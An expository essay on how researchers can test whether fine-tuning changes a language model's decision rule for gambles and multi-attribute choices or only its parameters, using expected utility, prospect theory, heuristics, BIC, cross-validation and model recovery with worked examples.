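# Does fine-tuning change how a language model decides, or only the parameters of its decision rule?

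## What it means to change a decision rule rather than its parameters

Fine-tuning trains a language model further after it has learned to predict text, usually on a much smaller and more specific dataset. It alters the network's weights and so changes the model's answers, including its choices between, say, two gambles or two products. Suppose a model mostly takes a risky gamble before fine-tuning and mostly takes the safe alternative afterward. The training may have produced a different decision rule, such as a shortcut that considers only the worst outcome. Or the old rule may still describe the model's choices, with only the risk tolerance lowered. Psychologists and economists have faced the same ambiguity in human choices for decades, and the candidate rules below come from their work.

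Developers can fine-tune a language model in several ways, none of which specifies a decision rule. In supervised fine-tuning, they supply prompts with the answers they want, and training raises the probability of those answers token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Preference-based methods use pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other. The best-known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, with a frozen copy of the original model as the baseline. Reinforcement learning can work without example answers. The model generates its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Even if a developer rewards choices with high expected value, the reward depends only on the choices, and more than one rule can produce them.

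### How a model's answer becomes data

The researcher writes two options into a prompt under labels such as A and B and asks for one letter. She can then ask the same question many times with random sampling switched on and calculate how often the model chooses each option, so 70 answers of B in 100 give a choice proportion of 0.70. Alternatively, she can read the probabilities that the network assigns to the tokens "A" and "B" just before it answers, and rescale them to add up to one. The second method takes a single pass and has no sampling error. *MMDM* (2026), a benchmark of decision making, covers 28 models that return option probabilities directly, through a scoring component or a single decoding step, without generated reasoning. However, a model that first reasons in text may choose a different letter, so studies of reasoning models generally have to sample complete answers. Swapping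 the labels between repetitions is also prudent, because a model may favour the letter A regardless of which option it labels.

Either way, the result is a proportion for each pair of options, which is also how researchers summarise human choices. In *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) calculated the share of B answers for each distinct pair, both for people and for simulated theories, and then measured how much the two sets of shares differed.

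### Rules for choosing between gambles

The oldest candidate is expected value, the sum of an option's payoffs, each multiplied by its probability:

EV = Σ pᵢxᵢ

Expected utility passes each payoff through a utility function first. A common choice is a power function with one adjustable exponent:

EU = Σ pᵢu(xᵢ), with u(x) = x^α for gains

Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2006), in *The Priority Heuristic*, trace the idea to Daniel Bernoulli, who proposed in 1738 that each further unit of money adds less utility than the one before. A utility function with an exponent below 1 has that property and makes the decision maker risk-averse. If the exponent is 1, the rule reduces to expected value.

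Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, transforms the probabilities as well:

V = Σ w(pᵢ)v(xᵢ), with v(x) = x^α for gains and −λ|x|^α for losses

A value of λ above 1 gives losses extra weight. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) applies this value function to people and language models in the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game in which players learn the payoffs of several decks by drawing from them. For the probabilities, Aushev, Clarte and colleagues (2023), in *Online Simulator-Based Experimental Design for Cognitive Model Selection*, use Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function:

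w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

When γ is below 1, prospect theory overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones. When γ equals 1, this distortion disappears and, for gains, prospect theory reduces to expected utility. The three formulas are therefore nested, meaning that fixing a parameter of the more general one gives the simpler one.

So far these are formulas for values. To predict how often a decision maker chooses A, researchers add a choice function, most often this one:

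P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ(V_A − V_B)))

Here θ is the choice sensitivity. When θ is zero, both options are equally likely to be chosen, and as θ grows, the option with the higher value comes to be chosen almost every time. Aushev and colleagues use a cruder alternative, a fixed probability ε of choosing the less valuable option, however large the difference in value.

The priority heuristic, which Brandstätter and colleagues proposed as a description of human choice, assigns no overall value to any option. For gambles with gains only, a person using it first compares the minimum gains. If these differ by at least a tenth of the largest gain on offer, they choose the option with the higher minimum. Otherwise, they compare the probabilities of the minimum gains, and if these differ by at least ten percentage points, they choose the option whose minimum is less likely. If neither difference is large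 enough, they choose the option with the higher maximum gain. The thresholds are fixed, so the rule has no free parameters unless one adds an error rate.

Researchers dispute how well the priority heuristic describes people's choices. Across 260 problems, Brandstätter and colleagues found that it predicted 87% of majority choices, against 77% for cumulative prospect theory, the 1992 revision of prospect theory. *Testing the Generalizability of the Priority Heuristic to Two-Stage Decision Making Tasks* (Fisher, Larue and Schmidt, 2025) reviews later work in which rival models did as well or better once researchers estimated their parameters properly, and the heuristic did poorly on gambles with three outcomes. For language models, the heuristic is useful mainly as a contrast, because it never multiplies a payoff by a probability.

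### Two gambles

In one problem, the choice is between $40 for sure and a 50% chance of $100, otherwise nothing. In the other, it is between $12 for sure and a 95% chance of $100, otherwise nothing. For each rule, the table gives the value of the sure option, then the value of the gamble.

| Rule | $40 or a 50% chance of $100 | $12 or a 95% chance of $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 40 against 50: gamble | 12 against 95: gamble |
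| Expected utility, u(x) = √x | 6.32 against 5: sure amount | 3.46 against 9.5: gamble |
| Prospect theory, α = 1, γ = 0.5 | 40 against 35.4: sure amount | 12 against 67.9: gamble |
| Priority heuristic | minimum gains 40 and 0, threshold 10: sure amount | minimum gains 12 and 0, threshold 10: sure amount |

We learn very little about how a model decides from seeing it take the $40. It could make that choice because of a curved utility function, a distorted probability, or a heuristic that stops before using the probabilities. Among power utility functions alone, any exponent below about 0.76 produces the same choice.

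In the $12 problem, by contrast, expected utility favors the sure $12 only if the exponent is below about 0.024. A decision maker with an exponent that low would also take a sure $1 over an 89% chance of $100. With any ordinary degree of risk aversion, expected utility favors the gamble.

Brandstätter and colleagues, however, restrict their heuristic to difficult choices, in which the expected values are not far apart. In a set of 450 problems, it predicted worse than its rivals once one expected value exceeded the other by a factor of about two. In the $12 problem the factor is about eight, so a language model that takes the $12 is applying the steps of the heuristic where its inventors would not expect a person to do so. Raising the sure amount to $60 reduces the factor to 1.6. Expected value and square-root utility still favour the gamble, and the heuristic still favours the sure amount.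 People seem to prefer the gamble here, since Brandstätter and colleagues reproduce a median certainty equivalent (the sure amount that a person finds exactly as good as the gamble) of $78 for a 95% chance of $100.

Expected utility theory cannot explain some pairs of choices. Kahneman and Tversky offered people 3,000 for sure or an 80% chance of 4,000, and 80% took the sure amount. When the options were a 25% chance of 3,000 or a 20% chance of 4,000, 65% chose the chance of 4,000. The first majority choice requires u(3,000)/u(4,000) to be greater than 4/5, and the second requires it to be smaller. No utility function can satisfy both, whatever its form or exponent. Prospect theory can accommodate the pair through its weighting function, and the priority heuristic can do so through its thresholds. Cyclic choices can distinguish between these two rules. The heuristic can lead a chooser to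 take A over B, B over C, C over D, D over E and then E over A. Errors aside, this is impossible under any rule that gives each option a fixed value.

Such diagnostic problems can be uncommon. On the 260 problems of Brandstätter and colleagues, the priority heuristic and one fitted version of cumulative prospect theory made the same prediction 89% of the time. When cumulative prospect theory was given parameters from three different data sets, the three pairs of versions agreed on 92%, 80% and 60% of problems. Two unrelated rules can therefore differ less in their predictions than two parameter settings of one rule, so the size of a behavioural shift after fine-tuning does not show whether the rule or only its parameters changed. *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice can mimic predictions of utility-stage models* makes a similar case for a simpler heuristic, which picks the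 option that is better on the dimension where the options vary most.

### Rules for options with several attributes

Many choices come without stated payoff probabilities. Jagadish and colleagues asked people to pick the better of two products, each rated by several experts, and told them how accurate each expert was. The researchers describe three classic rules for such problems.

Weighted adding multiplies each attribute value by the attribute's weight, sums the results, S(A) = Σ wₖaₖ, and chooses the option with the higher sum. Tallying ignores the weights and the sizes of the differences, and chooses the option that is ahead on more attributes. Take-the-best goes through the attributes from most to least valid and chooses the option that is ahead on the first attribute where the options differ.

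Suppose four experts have accuracies of 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%. Only the most accurate expert approves product A, and the other three approve product B. Take-the-best selects A. Tallying selects B by three votes to one, and weighted adding, with the accuracies as weights, selects B by 2.1 to 0.9. If instead the top two experts approve A and the bottom two approve B, tallying produces a tie, while weighted adding selects A by 1.7 to 1.3.

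These rules also need an error term before they can be fitted to data. In *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic*, Peltola, Jokinen and Kaski (2019) let the outcome of take-the-best flip with a probability below one half. They estimate the order of the attributes and the direction in which each one counts, which gives 384 possible configurations for four attributes. Take-the-best therefore has parameters of its own, and a model that switches from comparing options on quality first to comparing them on price first may still be using the same rule.

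Two different rules in one model can be two values of the same parameter in another. One run of Jagadish and colleagues' system produced a model that weights each expert by their stated accuracy raised to some power. An exponent near 0 makes all weights equal and reproduces tallying, an exponent of 1 gives ordinary weighted adding, and a large exponent lets the best expert dominate, as in take-the-best. In the example with one expert against three, an exponent of 5 is enough to switch the choice to product A. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) similarly interprets very unequal weights in a single learning model as one-reason choice, equal weights as an equal-weight rule, and anything in between as weighted adding.

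A switch from tallying to take-the-best is then a structural change if the researcher's candidates are the three separate rules, and a parameter change if the only candidate is the one flexible formula. I see no way to define structural change that avoids this dependence on the choice of candidates, but a researcher can fix the list before looking at the data from the fine-tuned model.

### Four possible outcomes

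Once the researcher has listed candidate decision rules, she fits each one separately to the model's choices before and after fine-tuning. She compares the fits using information criteria, which penalise extra parameters, or cross-validation, which scores predictions on problems left out of the fitting.

Fine-tuning may change only the parameters, in which case the same decision model fits best before and after, but with different parameter values. If that model is expected utility and its exponent drops from 0.9 to 0.5, the language model switches from the gamble to the sure amount in the $40 problem but still chooses the gamble in the $12 problem.

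A change is structural if a different decision model fits best afterwards and no setting of the old one's parameters fits as well. A language model may have changed structurally if it used to follow expected utility and now takes the sure amount in the $40, $60 and $12 problems, yet still turns down a sure $1 for the 89% chance of $100. The new decision model may also be a mixture, in which each choice comes from one of several rules.

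Both findings concern behaviour. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), which compares risky choices by reasoning and conversational language models, uses its prospect-theory parameters as a compact summary of those choices and leaves open what mechanism produces them. That is sensible, because even people whose choices agree with expected value may not be computing it. *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice* cites a study by Cokely and Kelley in which participants reported their thoughts, and most of the choices that matched expected value came from simpler comparisons.

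Sometimes fine-tuning changes only the choice sensitivity, θ. Formally θ is a parameter like any other, but it deserves separate treatment because changing it leaves the ranking of the options the same. Under expected value, the gamble in the $40 problem is worth $10 more than the sure amount. A model takes the gamble 62% of the time with θ at 0.05 and 95% of the time with θ at 0.3. Anyone who tracked only the share of risky choices would mistake this increase for a greater appetite for risk. A problem in which the sure amount is worth more, such as $60 against a 50% chance of $100, can distinguish the two. There the same rise in θ cuts the share of gambles from 38% to 5%, whereas a greater appetite for risk would have raised it. Low sensitivity also makes the rule harder to identify. When Jagadish and colleagues replaced half or three quarters of simulated choices with coin flips, their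 system recovered the underlying rule less accurately as the share of coin flips rose.

Finally, it is possible that none of the candidate rules fits. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) reports this for the openly available models Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in choices between numerical lotteries. Prospect theory predicted their choices with large errors and improved little on a null model. The paper attributes this failure to the structure of the theory, not to unusual parameter values. Software will still return an exponent and a loss weight for such a model, but these estimates are meaningless. If the fit is poor both before and after fine-tuning, a difference between the two sets of estimates is not evidence of a parameter change.

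### Why the answer matters

If fine-tuning changes only a parameter, the old formula can still predict the model's choices once researchers re-estimate its exponent from a modest number of new choices. If the exponent is now 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will switch from a gamble on $100 to a sure amount at $25 when the chance of winning is 50%, and at $90.25 when it is 95%, even if researchers have tested neither case.

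After a structural change those predictions fail, in places the original test may not have covered. Under the priority heuristic, the switch comes at $10 for both gambles. The two rules agree on the $40 problem, so a researcher who saw only that problem and inferred an exponent of 0.5 would mispredict every choice between a 95% chance of $100 and a sure amount from $10 up to $90. Refitting the exponent would not make the formula work, because the estimate would depend on which problems were used. The exponent would have to be below 0.76 to fit the $40 problem, below 0.10 to fit the $60 problem, and below 0.024 to fit the $12 problem.

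## Comparing decision models before and after fine-tuning

To tell a structural change from a parameter change, a researcher can write several accounts that each cover the language model's choices before and after fine-tuning, then score each account against the data. One account might say that the model follows expected utility throughout, with a lower exponent after fine-tuning, while another might say that it switches from the priority heuristic to expected utility. Psychologists use the same statistics to test whether a drug or an illness alters a parameter of human choice. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) is a practical guide to these statistics.

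### The steps of the test

The researcher first looks for problems on which her candidate rules predict different choices. Wilson and Collins recommend simulating every candidate on the planned problems before collecting any data, because if the simulated choices look alike, the real ones are unlikely to separate the candidates. They also insist that rival models have a realistic chance of describing the behaviour. Showing that expected utility predicts choices better than a coin flip is weak evidence for it if the list contains no serious heuristic.

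Both versions of the language model then answer the same problems, with the same wording, answer format and sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random the answers are). Matching the wording and format is harder when the earlier version is a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked chat models a direct question but gave their base model an unfinished sentence to complete. When the prompts differ like this, a difference in choices could come from the prompt rather than from fine-tuning.

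Next she fits each candidate to each set of choices, which means finding the parameter values that make the observed choices most probable. The measure of fit is the log-likelihood:

LL = Σ ln p(cₜ)

Here p(cₜ) is the probability that the candidate assigns to the choice the language model made on trial t. Researchers often report the negative log-likelihood, NLL = −LL, where lower is better. Random guessing between two equally likely options gives an NLL of ln 2 ≈ 0.693 per choice, or about 693 for 1,000 choices. Search algorithms can stop at a local optimum, so Wilson and Collins advise restarting the search from several random points.

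A candidate with more parameters will almost always fit better. Wilson and Collins give the extreme case of a model with one parameter per choice, which fits perfectly and predicts nothing. Information criteria correct for this with a penalty:

AIC = 2·NLL + 2k

BIC = 2·NLL + k ln n

Here k is the number of free parameters and n is the number of choices. With eight or more choices, BIC penalizes each parameter more heavily than AIC does. In Bayesian terms, −0.5 × BIC approximates the logarithm of the evidence for a model. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* uses this approximation to estimate how often each model is the best account across a group of participants.

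The last step combines the fits into joint hypotheses. Under "no change", one candidate with one set of parameter values covers all the choices. Under "same rule, new parameters", the researcher fits the same candidate separately to the choices before and after fine-tuning. Under "different rule", she fits one candidate to the choices before and another to the choices after. In the last two cases, she adds up the two negative log-likelihoods and the two parameter counts. Two candidates yield two hypotheses of each kind. Five candidates yield five of each of the first two kinds but twenty "different rule" hypotheses, so with a long list, a hypothesis of that kind has many more chances to come out best by luck.

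An intermediate hypothesis is that fine-tuning changes only the choice sensitivity θ and leaves the exponent fixed. The researcher can check its prediction without fitting anything. Under the choice function given earlier, the log-odds of a choice equal θ times the difference in value. If only θ has changed, fine-tuning has multiplied the log-odds on every problem by the same factor, so a plot of the new log-odds against the old ones is a straight line through the origin. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) makes a related correction when it compares stages of post-training. It first maps a model's log-odds onto those of a reference predictor at equal quantiles, so that sharper predictions alone do not count as a change.

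### An invented example

In an invented example, a researcher has 1,000 choices from before fine-tuning and 1,000 from after. An expected utility model with two parameters, an exponent and a choice sensitivity, has a negative log-likelihood of 610 before fine-tuning and 480 after. A heuristic whose only parameter is an error rate has 560 before and 640 after. With 2,000 choices in total, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds a penalty of ln 2000 = 7.60 for each parameter.

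| Joint hypothesis | Total NLL | Parameters | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic, then expected utility | 560 + 480 = 1,040 | 3 | 2102.8 |
| Expected utility throughout, new parameters | 610 + 480 = 1,090 | 4 | 2210.4 |
| Heuristic throughout, new error rate | 560 + 640 = 1,200 | 2 | 2415.2 |
| Expected utility, then heuristic | 610 + 640 = 1,250 | 3 | 2522.8 |

BIC favors structural change by 107.6, and AIC favors it by 102. The researcher can also reject "no change" without fitting it, because one shared set of parameters cannot fit better than two separate sets. Expected utility with constant parameters therefore has a total NLL of at least 1,090 and a BIC of at least 2195.2.

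Both leading hypotheses use expected utility after fine-tuning, so they differ in fit only on the choices made before it. Finding the structural change required testing the language model before fine-tuning and fitting a decision model other than expected utility. A researcher who fitted only expected utility would have seen the fit improve from 610 to 480, probably with a new exponent and a higher sensitivity, and would have reported a parameter change.

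The heuristic fits better than the other rule, but it still fails to predict many choices. Assuming a constant error rate, an NLL of 560 means that it predicts about 75% of choices before fine-tuning, and an NLL of 640 means that it predicts about 66% afterwards. A third rule might describe the original model's choices better than either of these two.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) come close to this test in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, with expected utility as the only benchmark. In their task, a model recommends one of three flights in each of five rounds and learns a user's hidden preferences from the flights the user picks. They compared an unmodified Gemma-2 9B with two fine-tuned versions, one trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant and the other on the user's true choices. The unmodified model agreed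 with the ideal assistant at close to the chance rate of one third. The version trained on the assistant's recommendations agreed in 84% of cases, and the version trained on the user's choices in 69%. Starting both fine-tuned versions from the same model and using the same procedure is a control worth copying, because the difference between them must then come from the training signal.

Tsvilodub and colleagues then measured how far each version's option probabilities were from a policy that applies a choice function to expected utilities. Because the fine-tuned models were more decisive than the assistant, the researchers raised the policy's sensitivity parameter to 4. On wrong recommendations, this brought the policy slightly closer to the version with Bayesian training (a divergence of 0.38 instead of 0.42) but moved it away from the version trained on true choices (0.90 instead of 0.66).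 Higher sensitivity therefore does not explain the second version's errors. A different rule, such as recommending the flight most similar to the user's last pick, might explain them, but only a comparison with such a rule could show this.

### Five value models in the affect study

Marks and Vollberg compared candidate decision models and published scores for all of them. They asked how language models rate the feelings that monetary gains and losses would cause, and whether those ratings help explain the language models' choices. They did not fine-tune any language model, so their data illustrate how the comparison works but provide no direct evidence about the effects of training.

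In the gambling part, nine chat models chose between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes, for stakes from £0.20 to £12. Each model completed 30 runs with different random seeds. Each run had 90 choices in separate prompts, 30 with only gains, 30 with only losses, and 30 with a gain against a loss. Two models, gpt-5-nano and kimi-k2.5, also did runs of 45 choices with all the gambles listed in one prompt. Marks and Vollberg fitted five decision models. Four were expected value, expected utility, prospect theory with one exponent and a loss weight, and "full" prospect theory with separate exponents for gains and losses. The fifth replaced money with the language model's own ratings of how each outcome would feel. None of the five distorts probabilities.

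For choices in separate prompts, full prospect theory had the lowest BIC for six of the nine language models, and the three-parameter version had the lowest for two. The feelings-based candidate had the lowest BIC for the ninth, llama-4-maverick, although that model had no access to its own ratings when it chose. Every money-based candidate fitted llama-4-maverick's choices worse than a constant rate of gambling. Marks and Vollberg conclude that the feelings-based formula was simply a flexible curve, so a decision model can have the lowest BIC among the candidates and still be meaningless.

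These are the BIC scores for gpt-5-nano. The columns cover different numbers of choices, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

| Value model | Parameters | One choice per prompt | All choices in one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 1 | 879.4 | 523.8 |
| Expected utility | 2 | 886.4 | 528.7 |
| Prospect theory | 3 | 871.5 | 532.5 |
| Full prospect theory | 4 | 736.2 | 538.8 |
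| Feelings-based | 3 | 2161.0 | 531.2 |

If the columns came from before and after fine-tuning, the switch from prospect theory to expected value as the best-scoring model would be a change in parameters, not in the decision rule, because expected value is prospect theory with its curvature, loss and probability parameters all set to 1. In the right-hand column, full prospect theory fits slightly better than expected value, with an NLL of 255.0 versus 258.3. It scores worse overall because its three extra parameters reduce 2·NLL by 6.6 but add a penalty of 21.6.

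Comparing the joint hypotheses can mislead in the same way. Summing the published fits gives a BIC of about 1263 for "full prospect theory, then expected value" and about 1281 for "full prospect theory throughout, new parameters". The first hypothesis seems to describe a structural change, and its BIC is 18 points lower, but it is only a special case of the other, with three parameters fixed at 1 in the second condition.

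If a language model instead moves from expected value to curved values and a loss weight, no setting of expected value's single parameter will fit the later choices, so the change counts as structural under the definition. It seems odd that reversing a change should change its label. A researcher can avoid this by entering each nested family as one candidate, represented by its most general member, and reserving "structural" for moves between families, such as from prospect theory to the priority heuristic.

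### Candidates missing from the list

The gpt-5-nano results also show how much omitting a candidate decision model can matter. With one choice per prompt, gpt-5-nano took the gamble 99.9% of the time when the gamble had the higher expected value and 0.2% of the time when it had the lower. In the 571 choices where the expected values were equal, it gambled only 14% of the time. The expected-value model has to predict 50% for a tie, whatever the sensitivity, so ties account for 571 × 0.693 = 396 of its total NLL of 435.8.

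A candidate that follows expected value, with one extra parameter for the probability of gambling on a tie, would have an NLL of about 271 and a BIC of about 558, which is 178 points better than full prospect theory. With all the choices in one prompt, gpt-5-nano gambled on 44% of ties, so under this candidate the two conditions differ mainly in the tie-breaking rate, which rises from 14% to 44%. We devised this rule after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new problems. But a slight preference for certainty between otherwise equal options can give prospect theory a good score even if the language model's value function isn't curved.

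Research on human choice has had the same problem on a larger scale. He, Analytis and Bhatia (2022) compared 58 published models of risky choice and found that a version of cumulative prospect theory predicted best. They concluded that curved payoffs and distorted probabilities were the key mechanisms. Their comparison left out models that predict only by simulation, including BEAST, which had won two open prediction competitions. In BEAST, a person imagines a few outcomes of each option, sometimes considering only the worst payoff or treating all payoffs as equally likely, and compares the averages. *Beyond analytic bounds* (Agassi and Plonsky, 2024) added BEAST and a more flexible version of it to the comparison.

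The flexible version of BEAST, which does not curve payoffs or systematically distort probabilities, came fifth on gambles with gains and losses and tenth on gambles with gains only. The choice of problems also mattered. The flexible version beat all 58 other models on the only two data sets made up entirely of randomly selected problems. The original BEAST did worst on problems that experimenters had designed to produce particular context effects. A before-and-after test on a language model will be open to the same objection if its candidate decision models are all formulas that are easy to fit, or if its problems all test one textbook effect.

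### Repeated answers are not new problems

Human participants usually answer each problem once or twice, but a language model can answer the same prompt many times. Suppose the 1,000 choices before fine-tuning in the invented example were 20 answers to each of 50 problems. The repetitions improve the estimates of the 50 choice proportions, but they do not show whether the rule also holds for a new problem. BIC nevertheless uses n = 1,000, although one could argue equally well for n = 50, and the formula does not specify which is correct.

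The sample size used in the BIC penalty can determine which model wins. Marks and Vollberg also had kimi-k2.5 make choices with its earlier ratings and choices in view. The feelings-based candidate had a BIC of 984.8, far better than the 1393.3 of prospect theory with one set of parameters for all 30 runs. But when they fitted prospect theory to each run separately, with 90 parameters in total, its BIC fell to 819.4 and it beat the feelings-based candidate. They based the penalty for each run's parameters on that run's own 45 choices, so each parameter added ln 45 = 3.8 to the BIC. If they had used all 1,350 choices, each parameter would have added 7.2, the BIC would have been about 1,125, and the feelings-based candidate would have won. Their choice of penalty is reasonable, since only a run's own choices carry information about its parameters.

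No simple rule describes a neural network exactly, so a researcher using BIC can also reject any simple rule by sampling enough answers. For example, a simple rule might predict that the model gambles 70% of the time on a problem where the true rate is 72%, while a richer rule gets the rate right with one more parameter. With 1,000 answers, the richer rule improves 2·NLL by about 3 on average, less than its penalty of 6.9. With 10,000 answers, it improves 2·NLL by about 20 against a penalty of 9.2, so BIC favors the richer rule. If the researcher reads the option probabilities directly from the network, there is no sample and n has no meaning.

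Cross-validation doesn't require n or a parameter count. The researcher fits each candidate model on some problems, scores its predictions on the others, and repeats this until every problem has been used for testing. Agassi and Plonsky divided each participant's choice tasks into ten groups and predicted each group from the other nine. They dropped one data set because its participants had faced many of the tasks twice, so the same task would have appeared in both the fitting and the test data.

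Splitting a language model's individual answers at random will almost certainly put answers to the same problem in both the training and test data. A table that merely stored each problem's choice proportion would then score very well, even though it couldn't predict choices on a new problem. All repetitions of a problem therefore have to go into the same fold, along with its paraphrases and the version with labels A and B swapped. The folds should also be the same before and after fine-tuning.

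For a before-and-after test, squared error or log-likelihood is a safer score than correlation, which can miss a change in choice sensitivity. If a candidate predicts choice rates of 45% and 55% where the language model's rates are 10% and 90%, the correlation is still perfect. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* relies mainly on correlation to score its fitted models on held-out data, although it finds that mean squared error usually leads to the same conclusion.

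With enough problems, cross-validation will also select a richer rule that is only slightly better than a simple one. But it measures how much better the richer rule predicts choices on new problems, and the researcher can decide beforehand how small a difference to ignore. In the 70% example, the richer rule gains only about 0.001 in log-likelihood per choice.

She also needs a margin of error, which she can get by resampling whole problems and repeating the comparison. *Represented but misread* (2026) measures how well base and post-trained models tell human from AI writing on the same texts, and it similarly uses a bootstrap that resamples groups of data. With 16 labelled examples in the prompt, sensitivity on chat texts rose by 0.55 for the base version of OLMo 2 7B and by 0.01 for the post-trained version. The 95% interval for the difference between these increases was 0.27 to 0.83.

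Marks and Vollberg resampled whole runs. They note that the resulting intervals cover variation in the problems, their order and the random sampling of answers, for one model and one set of prompts. Collecting more runs narrows the intervals but doesn't show that the finding holds with a new prompt.

### Checking that the comparison can find the right rule

Even a careful comparison may not be able to distinguish the candidate models on the chosen problems. Researchers check this with model recovery, in which they simulate choices from each candidate, fit all the candidates to every simulated data set, and count how often each one wins. The results form a confusion matrix, with 1s on the diagonal if the comparison always finds the model that generated the data. *Estimation-uncertainty affects decisions with and without learning opportunities* simulated 200 virtual participants per model,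 with parameters drawn from a broad range. *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating* simulated 12 models with parameter values fitted to its participants, and ruled out confusion between its two winning models. Using fitted values is more relevant once real data are available, because recovery can be good for some parameter values and poor for others.

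For fine-tuning, the researcher should simulate pairs of data sets and classify the change between the two data sets in each pair. The confusion matrix might look like this invented example, in which each row adds up to 1.

| Simulated change | Verdict: no change | Verdict: new parameters | Verdict: different rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| New parameters | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
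| Different rule | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.75 |

If the three situations are equally likely beforehand, a verdict of "different rule" is right 94% of the time (0.75 divided by that column's total). A verdict of "new parameters" is right only 74% of the time, because the comparison misclassifies almost a quarter of the structural changes as parameter changes. With this matrix, researchers should therefore be much less confident in a finding of only new parameters than in a finding of a new rule.

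Model recovery can also help choose the model-selection criterion. *The Consistency of Prior Movements Shapes Locomotor Use-Dependent Learning*, a study of walking, simulated 1,000 data sets per condition from each of two models and found that AIC separated them better than BIC did. BIC's heavier penalty can favor the simpler model even when the richer one produced the data. The criteria could rank differently on other problems, so the simulation is worth running each time.

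Wilson and Collins stress that all of this is a best case, because one of the candidate models generated the simulated choices. A language model's choices probably don't come from any of the candidates.

### Curvature against choice sensitivity

Even after one decision model has been found to fit best, its parameters may be hard to interpret. In expected utility, the exponent and the choice sensitivity θ can compensate for each other. In the earlier choice between $40 for sure and a 50% chance of $100, an exponent of 1 with θ = 0.05 and an exponent of 0.9 with θ = 0.129 both predict gambling 62% of the time. Part of the increase in θ only reflects a change of units, because the lower exponent reduces the utility of $100 from 100 to 63. Someone who compared only the two values of θ might wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had made the model more than twice as decisive.

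When the sure amount is raised to $60, the two settings predict different rates of gambling, 38% and 26%. A problem set therefore needs sure amounts on both sides of the point of indifference. Wilson and Collins suggest simulating choices with unrelated parameter values and checking whether the estimates are correlated. If they are, changes in one parameter can compensate for changes in another, and the researcher should rewrite the formula or change the problems. She can also report the predicted choice proportions or certainty equivalents, which do not depend on the units of utility.

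The loss weight has a similar weakness, as Marks and Vollberg explain. It does not affect choices between gains. In choices between losses, it multiplies the value of both options, so its effect cannot be distinguished from that of the choice sensitivity. Measuring it therefore requires gambles that combine a possible gain with a possible loss.

High sensitivity makes all of these estimates less reliable. Wilson and Collins simulated a learning task with two slot machines and recovered the sensitivity well only between roughly 1 and 10. Above that range, different values lead to almost the same behaviour. Marks and Vollberg had this problem in their second study, which presented the choices as stock trades. Three of the six combinations of model and condition gave identical choices throughout, never buying a stock whose possible gain equalled its possible loss. For all three, the software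 estimated a loss weight of 1.106 with a narrow 95% interval of 1.101 to 1.115, even though any weight slightly above 1 would reproduce the choices. Marks and Vollberg therefore do not interpret these parameters when the fitted model predicts at least 98% of choices.

Fine-tuning often makes a model more decisive, so its decision-rule parameters may be harder to estimate after training. Option probabilities can help if they are available, because they show the difference between 0.99 and 0.9999, while sampled answers would nearly always be the same in both cases. Otherwise, the researcher needs problems where the model is closer to indifferent between the options.

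### Choosing problems that separate the rules

Some problems distinguish between candidate decision models much better than others. Suppose two candidates are equally plausible so far. If one predicts that the language model will choose the gamble 90% of the time and the other predicts 10%, an answer provides, on average, about eighteen times as much information about which candidate is right as it would if they predicted 60% and 40%. If both predict 90%, the answer provides no information about which is right, however often the language model repeats it.

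Aushev and colleagues criticise the usual practice of collecting a lot of data on a fixed set of problems chosen by intuition, because nobody knows in advance how informative the data will be. Adaptive methods choose each new problem based on the answers so far. Their proposed adaptive method selects problems on which the models and parameter values that are still plausible would produce the most varied responses. It works for models that can only make predictions by simulation, which would include BEAST. In most of their simulated studies, it took less than a minute, while competing methods took an hour.

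Because a language model can answer many problems quickly, a simpler approach is possible. The researcher can generate thousands of random gambles, calculate each candidate rule's predictions over a plausible range of parameters, and keep the gambles on which the rules disagree whatever the parameter values. If she uses an adaptive method instead, she should give every problem it selects to both versions of the model. Otherwise, the best-fitting rule could change just because the two versions faced different problems.

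Agassi and Plonsky's results show that a decision rule can predict choices better than its rivals on specially constructed gambles but worse on random ones, which is a reason not to rely on diagnostic problems alone. A second set of randomly drawn problems, not used for fitting, can test whether the rule that did best also predicts the fine-tuned model's ordinary choices.

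## When two decision rules are at work at once

The comparison so far has given each version of the language model a single rule. But a model might look only at worst outcomes in some of its answers and weigh payoffs by their probabilities in others. A mixture model allows for this by giving each rule a share. The probability of a choice c is then the average of the rules' predictions, weighted by the shares:

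P(c) = π·P₁(c) + (1 − π)·P₂(c)

In the earlier example, the model chooses between $12 for sure and a 95% chance of $100. Rule 1 is the priority heuristic with an error rate of 10%, so it predicts the $12 with probability 0.9. Rule 2 is expected utility with a square-root utility function and a choice sensitivity of about 0.49, which predicts the $12 with probability 0.05. If the heuristic's share π is 0.6, the model takes the $12 with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.54 + 0.02 = 0.56.

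If the model takes the $12, the probability that the heuristic produced this choice is 0.54/0.56 = 0.96 by Bayes' rule. If the model gambles, the probability is 0.06/0.44 = 0.14. The $40 problem is much less informative. The heuristic takes the sure amount there with probability 0.9 and the other rule does so with probability 0.66, so a choice of the $40 raises the heuristic's probability only from 0.60 to 0.67. All these figures assume that one of the two rules produced the choice.

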